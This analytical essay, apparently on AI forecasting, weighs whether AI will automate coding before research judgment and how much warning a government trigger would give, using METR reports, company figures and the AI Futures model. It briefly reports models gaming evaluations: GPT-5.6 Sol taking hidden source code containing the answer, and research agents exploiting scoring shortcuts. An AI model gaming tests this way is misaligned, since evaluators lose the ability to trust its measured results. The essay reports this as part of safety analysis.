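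Anthropic's researchers got a much better result on a different problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. In their main test, a 0.5-billion-parameter model labelled which of two chat replies was better, often wrongly, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned from those labels. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with entirely correct labels.

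Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Without prescribed steps, the agents proposed ideas, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings on a forum. Some succeeded with approaches the researchers had expected to fail.

The comparison was uneven because the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried many random starting points and kept the best. On a maths version of the problem, they found that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without learning from the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues therefore kept the maths and coding versions out of the main search.

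The ideas worked less well in other settings. The agents' best method also worked on the maths and coding versions, but another good method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough.

People also contributed some of the research judgment. Wen and colleagues started each agent on a different line of research. Agents without this guidance converged on a few familiar ideas, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. Similarly, when Si, Yang and colleagues trained a model to propose ideas, it settled on two easy ones.

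### Whether the divide is about checking

Wen and colleagues call their problem "outcome-gradable" and think AI can already automate research on such problems. If they are right, the important difference may be between work a program can check and work it can't, and both kinds include coding and research. This fits the agents' success on the weak-to-strong problem, where they did far more than write code. It also fits Kirgis and colleagues' results, where the code either ran or crashed but no program could measure progress on the research question.

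InnovationEval is harder to explain this way, because it also had a score. The human standard was much higher, since the models had to match a new technique that was good enough to publish. Feedback was probably slower too. One training run took under two hours in the weak-to-strong study. 3,000 GPU-hours would cover only seven tests at the roughly 407 GPU-hours that Wang, Liu and colleagues needed for one test of reinforcement learning on code. Epoch AI's experiments may have needed less compute, but a check helps an agent much less if the agent can use it only a few times rather than all day.

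AI does best where results can be checked quickly, with few resources, and in ways that are hard to game. Much of coding can be checked this way, though not all of it, and so can some research. The premise that code can be checked and research judgment mostly can't is therefore too broad. AI could take over parts of research before the last parts of coding.

Someone still has to design the checks, and Wen and colleagues expect this to become the bottleneck as agents take over proposing and testing ideas. They had to remove patterns from their own data that would have let agents score well without solving the problem, but the agents found others.

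There is some evidence that AI is bad at designing checks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November 2026 update on the abilities of public models. In one task, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. METR's staff are demanding judges of evaluations, but their high standard is the one that matters if AI is to choose its own research goals. On another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

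It is also unclear how far AI companies could get on checkable work alone. Improvements in a model's speed or cost are easy to measure, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect quick progress there. They don't expect it to lead to explosive progress overall, because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. For example, if AI sped up 70% of the work a hundredfold and left the other 30% unchanged, the whole would take 0.30 + 0.70/100 = 0.307 of the original time, a speedup of only about 3.3 times. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also worked on the study of the two unpublished papers, acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI research is open-ended.

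### What the companies report

Anthropic's figures seem to show coding far ahead of research. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings used in that estimate.

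The two percentages measure different things. The 90% includes code that Claude writes even when an engineer plans the project, divides it into tasks and reviews the work. Leading a piece of work means taking over some of that direction. It would be fairer to compare the shares of programming and research projects that Claude leads. The 26% presumably includes some programming too.

The share of work that Claude leads has also grown quickly, from under 1% in February. The share of code has little room left to grow, so the gap between the two will shrink if the trend continues. Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR's staff saw internal evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative.

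OpenAI's figures are more detailed and give less support to the idea that coding comes first. The company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), writing for the technology news site TechRadar, reports that the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

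If AI were always better at coding than at research judgment, these two figures should be reversed. Monitoring a training run mostly means interpreting measurements and deciding whether something is wrong. Writing serving code is programming, and an automated test can measure the code's speed and compare its output with the correct output. But this code has to work on large numbers of processors at once, and a small mistake can make a model slower or subtly worse. Monitoring may be comparatively easy because many runs go wrong in familiar ways.

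The comparison is only rough, because OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over. They may give agents routine monitoring and their most troublesome serving code. The comparison is still good evidence that some programming remains difficult for AI. A company doesn't have an Automated Coder if its agents fail three times out of four at an important part of its programming, even when they have become good at parts of research.

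Agents can be useful even with a low success rate, because a researcher can run several attempts and keep one that works, as long as checking them takes less time than doing the task. OpenAI's heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on agents, according to Udinmwen, so the company apparently considers this worthwhile.

### Why time horizons are shorter at work

On METR's benchmark, models appear to handle much longer tasks than these. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark's time horizons at 80% success with those OpenAI and Google found for their own work. By one estimate, the frontier horizon on the benchmark was 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times as long as Google's, which would make the internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the benchmark horizons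 are 33 and 41 times as long.

The horizons that Naam uses for the benchmark are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. METR's own measurements have become less certain too. METR (2026) found more cheating attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model took hidden source code that contained the answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

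The human times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain, but not by enough to explain the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions. If METR's human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between individuals, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so errors in the human times probably didn't create the trend.

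The biggest reason is probably that workplace tasks are less well defined than METR's original tasks, which had clear instructions and a definite way to succeed. At work, a task can depend on an undocumented decision or a colleague's preferences, and the person who assigned it may not know exactly what they want. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

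Requiring 80% success makes the difference look larger. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably around two hours, or about ten times their 80% horizon. With a gap that wide, task length can't be the only reason agents fail. If 15% of tasks were impossible as assigned, whatever their length, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others (0.80/0.85) to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon could be very short even if it did well on long tasks. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of the main objections to the comparison.

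A ratio of horizons can also exaggerate a difference in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. If the same is true of workplace tasks, a small improvement in ability could raise OpenAI's 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the ratio from 33 to about 13.

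Even so, the longest horizons are a poor measure of what work a company can hand over to a model. Naam is right that a model with a benchmark horizon of many hours may need help with tasks that take a person 15 minutes. METR seems to recognize the problem, since its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. But for many of the longest tasks, it had to estimate how long a person would take.

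The rate of improvement is less clear. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Yet OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Both could be true if agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, whose models might be ahead.

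### Progress that pass-or-fail scores can miss

A rejected paper or a failed task shows that a model is below some standard, but not whether it is getting closer. AI's research judgment could therefore improve steadily while every attempt still fails.

A researcher in MATS, an AI safety training programme, tested this idea by giving 12 models, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each to reproduce the same experiment. In the experiment, which came from a 2018 paper on AI debate, two debaters argue about which handwritten digit an image shows, one telling the truth and the other lying. They take turns revealing pixels, which they choose by searching through possible moves. After six pixels, a small neural network decides who is right. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

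Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, and all three by GPT-5.6 succeeded. A pass-or-fail test would have made the ability seem to appear suddenly, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as empty placeholders, o1 produced a real search in one of its three attempts, and o3 got nearly everything right. Some of the late failures resulted from small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar help its opponent.

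Such a jump can occur because errors compound over the requirements, as they do over the steps of a long task. A model that meets each of 14 independent requirements 80% of the time succeeds in only 4% of attempts, but at 99% it succeeds in 87%. Most of the visible progress therefore comes at the end, even if the model improves at a constant rate.

The researcher adds that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for training with verifiable rewards, because early attempts were too poor for a check to tell them apart. The same 14 requirements became useful once models could meet some of them. Some research tasks that look uncheckable now might become checkable as models improve.

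However, the experiment mostly tested programming. The 2018 paper had already supplied the idea, the design and the right answer, and the models may have read about it in training. It is much harder to write 14 requirements for a question that nobody has answered. The results show that steady progress can be invisible, but they don't show that the models' research judgment is improving.

Graded scores for open-ended research could provide that evidence. InnovationEval's share of the gain is one such score, though so far it covers only one technique. Kirgis and colleagues' graders also marked each paper on separate qualities, and gave the persona paper 3 out of 4 for originality but 1 out of 4 for clarity. The team plans to run more research questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If research judgment is improving, the graders' marks should rise well before anyone accepts a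 paper.

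## From the order of skills to months of warning

Even if AI's research judgment clearly lags behind its coding skill, we can't infer from the order alone how long the gap will be. AI could finish taking over coding two weeks or ten years before it takes over the rest of AI research.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is an attempt to turn the order of skills into months of warning. It estimates how much AI's judgment must still improve once AI can do all the coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder, and how fast that judgment is improving by then. Only some of its parameters come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo, one of its makers, thinks it is the best model of automated AI research so far. But he trusts it less on the speed of progress after the Automated Coder than on when the Automated Coder arrives, and the amount of warning depends on that speed.

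### From faster coding to more experiments

An AI company learns by running experiments. Each one needs somebody to program it and processors to run it on. The model combines these two inputs into experiment throughput *X*, the amount of experimenting the company gets done in a given time:

$$X = \left(w\,C^{\rho} + (1-w)\,L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

*L* is effective coding labour and *C* is the computing available for experiments, both measured against a starting level of 1. The weight *w* sets how much computing matters, and the exponent *ρ* sets how well one input can replace the other. If *ρ* is close to zero, plentiful coding can largely make up for scarce computing. If it is strongly negative, the scarcer input sets the limit. The published value is −0.155, so shortages slow progress but don't stop it.

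Suppose AI multiplies effective coding labour by 30 while the computing stays the same. Suppose also that the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple. Then 30 to the power −0.155 is 0.590, and

$$X = (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.590)^{1/(-0.155)} = 0.795^{-6.45} \approx 4.4$$

Thirty times the coding gives only 4.4 times the experiments.

| Effective coding labour | Experiment throughput |
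|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 2.9 times |
| 30 times | 4.4 times |
| 100 times | 6.7 times |
| 1,000 times | 13 times |

The result depends heavily on the weights. If coding had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, thirtyfold coding labour would give 2.3 times the throughput, and with a weight of 0.7 it would give 8.9 times. Thirty times as many programmers may also not provide thirty times the effective labour, because 30 programmers who get in each other's way produce less than one who works 30 times as fast.

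Kokotajlo and Lifland had reached a similar view less formally in April 2025. They guessed that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast but software progress only about five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to run next.

Research judgment then multiplies the throughput. If the experiments a top researcher chooses are three times as valuable as a median researcher's, an AI with top judgment raises the 4.4 to about 13 without more processors. This is why the model's makers expect better judgment to drive most of any runaway acceleration, and further improvements in coding to matter less and less.

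None of these multiples measures the speed of AI progress. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and some of the progress comes from training on more processors, which better research doesn't directly provide.

### The distance left for judgment

If judgment follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 researchers, whom a Superhuman AI Researcher has to match, is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. Suppose AI's judgment improves by 1.5 standard deviations a year at the ordinary pace of progress, and that automated coding doubles the pace. These two numbers are only illustrations. An AI that has a median researcher's judgment when it takes over the coding then needs

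$$\frac{3.1}{1.5 \times 2} = 1.03 \text{ years, or about 12 months}$$

An AI that is already 2 standard deviations above the median has 1.1 left, which takes about 4 months. The table gives the gap in months for other starting points and speeds.

| AI's judgment when coding is automated | Ordinary pace | Doubled pace | Fourfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below the median | 33 | 16 | 8 |
| Median researcher | 25 | 12 | 6 |
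| 1 above the median | 17 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 above the median | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Coding comes first in every cell, but the gap ranges from two months to almost three years. The starting point affects the gap as much as the pace does, and nobody has measured the starting point on a scale like this one.

The calculation also treats judgment as one skill, which is probably its weakest assumption. AI may already be near the top of the scale for short experiments, as the TasteVal results suggest, and still be poor at choosing problems. The date would then depend on the part of judgment that lags most, and progress on the other parts would make the gap look shorter than it is.

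The 12-month estimate also assumes a constant pace, though better judgment should speed up the research that improves judgment. If the pace rose steadily from double to fourfold as the AI went from median to top, the 12 months would shrink to about nine. But the speed-up may not build on itself for long. Under the model's median settings from December 2025, if only judgment improves after full automation, each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

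### How the forecasts moved

The forecasters behind the model have changed their dates several times. Their main forecasts for the two milestones are below. The April 2025 row uses the superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made in | AI does all the coding | AI does all of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | March 2027 in the scenario | July 2027, if the coder arrives in March |
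| December 2025 | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland mid-2032 | Kokotajlo 2031 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo about the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | No later than the next column, by definition | Likely in 2027, according to all of them |

The March 2027 date comes from *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. They have since explained that they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI of human-level generality, and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

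Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the four-month gap in that forecast from estimates of what the AI might still lack. They gave a 25% chance that it would only need new training tasks of a similar cost, which people working without AI could supply in about two years. They gave a 30% chance that the training would need far more computing, and another 30% that it would need new science, and allowed about five years for each. They gave the remaining 15% to there being no gap.

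They then divided these times by the speed-up from AI, which they expected to grow from 5 times with a superhuman coder to 25 times with a superhuman researcher. Fitting four years of work into about four months requires an average speed-up of roughly 13. If the speed-up stayed at 5, the same work would take almost ten months. FutureSearch combined four other forecasts of the gap and got a median of six to seven months, with a 10% chance of more than two years.

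In December 2025, the new model moved the forecast for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, using Lifland's median settings. The forecasters attribute about one of the five years to new parameter estimates, another to slower expected growth in processors and staff, and another to counting experiment computing as an input, which the old model had left out. They attribute the other two years, more than any new evidence added, to lowering the assumed effect of AI on research before it can do all the coding. The old model had overstated that effect because it ignored that improvements get harder to find and because a bug exaggerated the help from partly capable AI.

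**August 2026.** The forecast dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project reported that by April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than he expected. By August, his median was November 2027.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also introduced a simpler method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that the uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, the excess takes 21 months (4.2 doublings) to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of May 2028.

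The starting value is very uncertain. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The same method gives a date of about May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2, and about September 2027 with 4. The August update called it encouraging that methods based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue gave similar dates. The methods are not fully independent, though, because the same people chose the inputs.

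Progress was still somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on measurable quantities at 65% of the scenario's pace, and the August estimate was 70% to 90%.

Between December and August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved more than two years earlier, but his medians for the two milestones stayed about a year apart. That difference is a rough sign of how much warning he expected, though the difference between two medians isn't the same as the median gap. The illustration also gives about a year for an AI that starts with median judgment.

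The last revision, in November 2026, was the most abrupt. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and named a METR report on Anthropic as their biggest single reason. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent rise in research judgment in a straight line, late 2027 by extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its work AI automates, and mid-2028 by extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

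They also kept only the simulated futures from their full model that matched METR's finding, and the median arrival in those was February 2027. The median was later when they also required AI's contribution in May to have been small, because that implied slower growth than in most of the matching futures. The date therefore depends heavily on how one interprets a single measurement at one company.

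### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

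The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

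Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the scores, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR says the figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

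Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that from public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out.

Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but the length of the gap depends on how fast research judgment improves. Models could be improving twice as fast as before at checkable work while their choice of research problems improves at the old rate, or hardly at all.

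METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret it.

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's two estimates into an AI-attributed speed-up of 1.7, meaning that AI progress runs 1.7 times as fast because AI helps with the research. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same number:

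$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

The same conversion turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into about 1.2 to 2.4, even if the 80% is exactly right. Before the report, the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that the speed-up would reach 1.7 by November. The group now estimates that reality is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz.

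### How much faster researchers would have to work

A speed-up of this size implies a much larger effect on researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through both better software and more training compute. If training compute is growing at the same rate as before, software progress has to be more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, to double the overall rate of progress.

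Software progress in turn needs both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress speeds up only by the square root of the researchers' speed-up, so researchers have to work roughly four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, because the company has already spent months using up the easier ideas at the faster rate. Anthropic's staff reported a similar speed-up, about 12 times, in informal Slack polls.

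Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, thinks such numbers can't be right. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experiment computing})^{0.45}$$

If researchers work 7 times as fast, the first factor rises to 2.9. Anthropic could then lose 91% of its experiment computing and still be no worse off than if it had all its computing but no AI, because 0.09 to the power 0.45 is about 1/2.9. It would also rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up the AI. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree to either trade.

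OpenAI asked its own researchers about similar trades. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing or 40% of its people to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, frontier AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. This estimate excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Anthropic may be further ahead. It also relies on people's guesses about situations they have never faced. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be only slightly larger than the survey implies.

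A controlled experiment would be better than either kind of self-report. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active work to speed up a model fine-tuning script. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

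This shows a large difference between two models released only months apart, and a comparison with no AI would presumably show a larger one. But it is one task, and a computer can check the result by timing the script. A researcher's week also includes meetings, vague problems and waiting, so this result doesn't establish either the 12 times or the 1.3 times figure.

### Other causes of the acceleration

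Anthropic may have sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. nostalgebraist (2024) made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report came out. In the public Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. That acceleration was at OpenAI, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast only in late 2025. If AI's help had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

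This explanation accounts quite well for the start of the acceleration. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's jump, so a company can evidently double its pace without them. The explanation also fits METR's view that other causes were at work in late 2025. It accounts less well for the continued faster pace, because METR's 80% refers to the current acceleration, and METR saw evidence about Anthropic's reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist did not.

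The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its progress should settle at the new rate and eventually slow, because no company can keep increasing the share of its computing used for reinforcement learning. Kokotajlo made a similar point in December 2025 about the faster growth in time horizons since 2024. If AI is doing more and more of the research, progress should keep getting faster. The public data since late 2025 follow a roughly straight line, which slightly favours nostalgebraist's explanation, but the data points are few and noisy.

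Tadepalli objects that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in what Anthropic uses for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help. On a logarithmic scale, that is 31% of a doubling, more than the 20% that METR leaves for everything except AI.

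Anthropic has probably also added processors, because more productive researchers can make better use of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that if experiment computing grew in proportion to AI's help, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Anthropic hasn't published the figures, so this growth is inferred from what a sensible company would do. One could also credit AI with some of the added processors, since Anthropic would have bought them because of AI. But the distinction between AI's help and added processors matters for the length of the gap, because a company can copy an AI researcher almost at will but can't copy a data center. An acceleration that needs both will slow down when processors run short.

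In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's report moved him strongly towards an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately towards the view that progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks it counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra research labour hardly helps without more processors. It doesn't test the milder view, that a lack of processors would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

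Google DeepMind's new models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, now do very well on benchmarks, which is some evidence that help from AI isn't decisive. Many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting the company among the leaders because they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead with the help of better internal models. The gap in internal models may still be wide, but a company with weaker ones has apparently been able to catch up in the models it releases publicly.

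Tadepalli also objects to treating METR's report as evidence about AI in general. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028. That would require an automated researcher to produce models that are good at law, management and many other fields, where data may be slow to collect and good work hard to recognize. The report covers only AI's effect on AI research, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly this would happen. If the objection is right, the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive some time before AI transformed other kinds of work, and a government would have more time to deal with those later effects. The gap between coding and research judgment would be no longer, however.

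Anthropic's models have very probably been improving faster on checkable tasks, since the acceleration appears in public scores as well as internal ones. It is much less certain that AI caused most of the acceleration. The 80% figure is a guess by people with unusually good access, about evidence outsiders can't examine, and Tadepalli's two objections both point to a lower number. If the AI-attributed speed-up is about 1.2, it wouldn't have surprised the forecasters in August, and their August dates would be a better guide than their November ones.

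### Acceleration before AI can do all the coding

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, any speed-up so far has come before full automation of coding. The five-premise argument for a coding trigger leaves out the possibility of an earlier speed-up. In that argument, AI starts to speed up research with the Automated Coder, and the lead time runs from that point.

The throughput formula gives no reason to expect the speedup to start suddenly. With equal weights, tripling effective coding labour gives 1.7 times as many experiments, a tenfold increase gives 2.9 times, and a thirtyfold increase gives 4.4 times. A company therefore gets much of the benefit while it still needs its programmers. METR (2026) raised this problem in May, when it criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.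 In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Early acceleration shortens the lead time because judgment improves faster before the Automated Coder arrives as well as after. Suppose that a year before it arrives, AI's judgment is 1 standard deviation below the median researcher's. At the ordinary pace, it gains 1.5 standard deviations that year and ends at +0.5. The remaining 2.6 then takes about ten months at the doubled pace that follows. But if the pace has already doubled a year early, judgment ends the year at +2, and the remaining 1.1 takes only about four months.

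Stubborn coding problems would shorten the lead time further. A few weaknesses, such as the trouble OpenAI's agents have with serving code, could delay the Automated Coder while everything else improves. In the same example, another six months at the doubled pace would take AI's judgment from +2 to +3.5, past the best human researcher. The first AI able to do all the coding would then already be a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the lead time would be zero.

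The November forecast comes close to this case. In the typical simulated future that matches METR's finding, AI's judgment was already about equal to a median researcher's in September 2026. At the illustrative doubled pace, it would match the best researcher's about a year later, in autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's August median forecast for the Automated Coder was November 2027. He would probably choose an earlier date now, and the September level of judgment was simulated, not measured. But the two dates are so close that it is unclear which skill would come first.

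If the objections are right and AI's help is still modest, there has been less hidden progress and a coding trigger would give more warning. The same is true if problem choice improves much more slowly than the rest of judgment. But the acceleration was hard to see from outside. METR dates it from October 2025 and published its estimate in November 2026, so the public learned of it 13 months after it began. If an automated researcher arrives at the end of 2027, those 13 months would be about half the time between the start of the acceleration and that arrival.

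## When a coding-based government warning would fire

A government can't use all the time between a trigger firing and an automated researcher arriving. Somebody has to discover that a company has crossed the threshold and tell the right officials, who then have to agree on a response and put it into force. The usable warning is whatever time remains:

$$\text{usable warning} = \text{lead time} - (\text{measuring} + \text{reporting} + \text{deciding})$$

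If the result is negative, the government's response starts after the automated researcher has arrived.

### Counting the delays

Suppose the trigger fires when AI takes over all of a company's coding, and the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives 12 months later. Kokotajlo's August forecasts for the two milestones are about that far apart.

The measuring delay depends first on how often companies are audited. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill published in June 2026, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If a company crossed the threshold at a random moment, the next audit would be three months away on average. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so the audit itself might add 2.5 months, for a total delay of 5.5 months. If the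 report then takes a month to reach the right officials, and an agency with existing legal powers needs three months to choose and enforce a response, the usable warning is 12 − (5.5 + 1 + 3) = 2.5 months.

The table compares this with two other arrangements, in months. The reporting and deciding times are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Measuring | Reporting | Deciding | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
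| Audits twice a year; an agency decides after the alarm | 5.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Auditors inside the company; officials agree on the response in advance | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Audits twice a year; Congress has to pass a law first | 5.5 | 1 | 18 | −12.5 |

A new law may take longer than eighteen months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and worries that policymakers' early steps are at least a year behind AI's progress. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has its own bill to promote, but the record in Congress supports his point that it acts slowly. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

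The executive branch can move much faster. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But hiring an auditor is a small demand, and a company would fight much harder against an order to restrict its research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median lead time in 2025 was four months. With that much warning, the agency in the first row would respond 5.5 months too late, while officials with a response ready would have 1.5 months to spare. A government has little influence over how quickly AI acquires research judgment, but it can act before any alarm to shorten its own delays.

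### Two triggers and three possible futures

A government could set its trigger at partial or full automation of coding. Suppose the partial trigger fires when AI completes half of a company's programming projects from a general request, with people only supervising. The full trigger fires when the company has an Automated Coder. The usable warning from each depends on how coding and judgment develop, and three cases cover most of the possibilities:

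- **Judgment lags.** AI goes from half the coding to all of it in nine months, and needs another 18 months to match the best researchers' judgment.
- **Judgment arrives with coding.** AI again takes nine months to finish taking over the coding, and by then its judgment is already as good as the best researcher's.
- **The last stretch of coding is slow.** AI needs 18 months to get from half the coding to all of it. Research is running at twice its old pace after six months, and judgment catches up while a few programming problems remain. The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher therefore arrive together.

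These numbers are only illustrations. With total delays of six months, halfway between the first two arrangements above, they give the following usable warnings.

| | Partial trigger | Full trigger |
|---|---|---|
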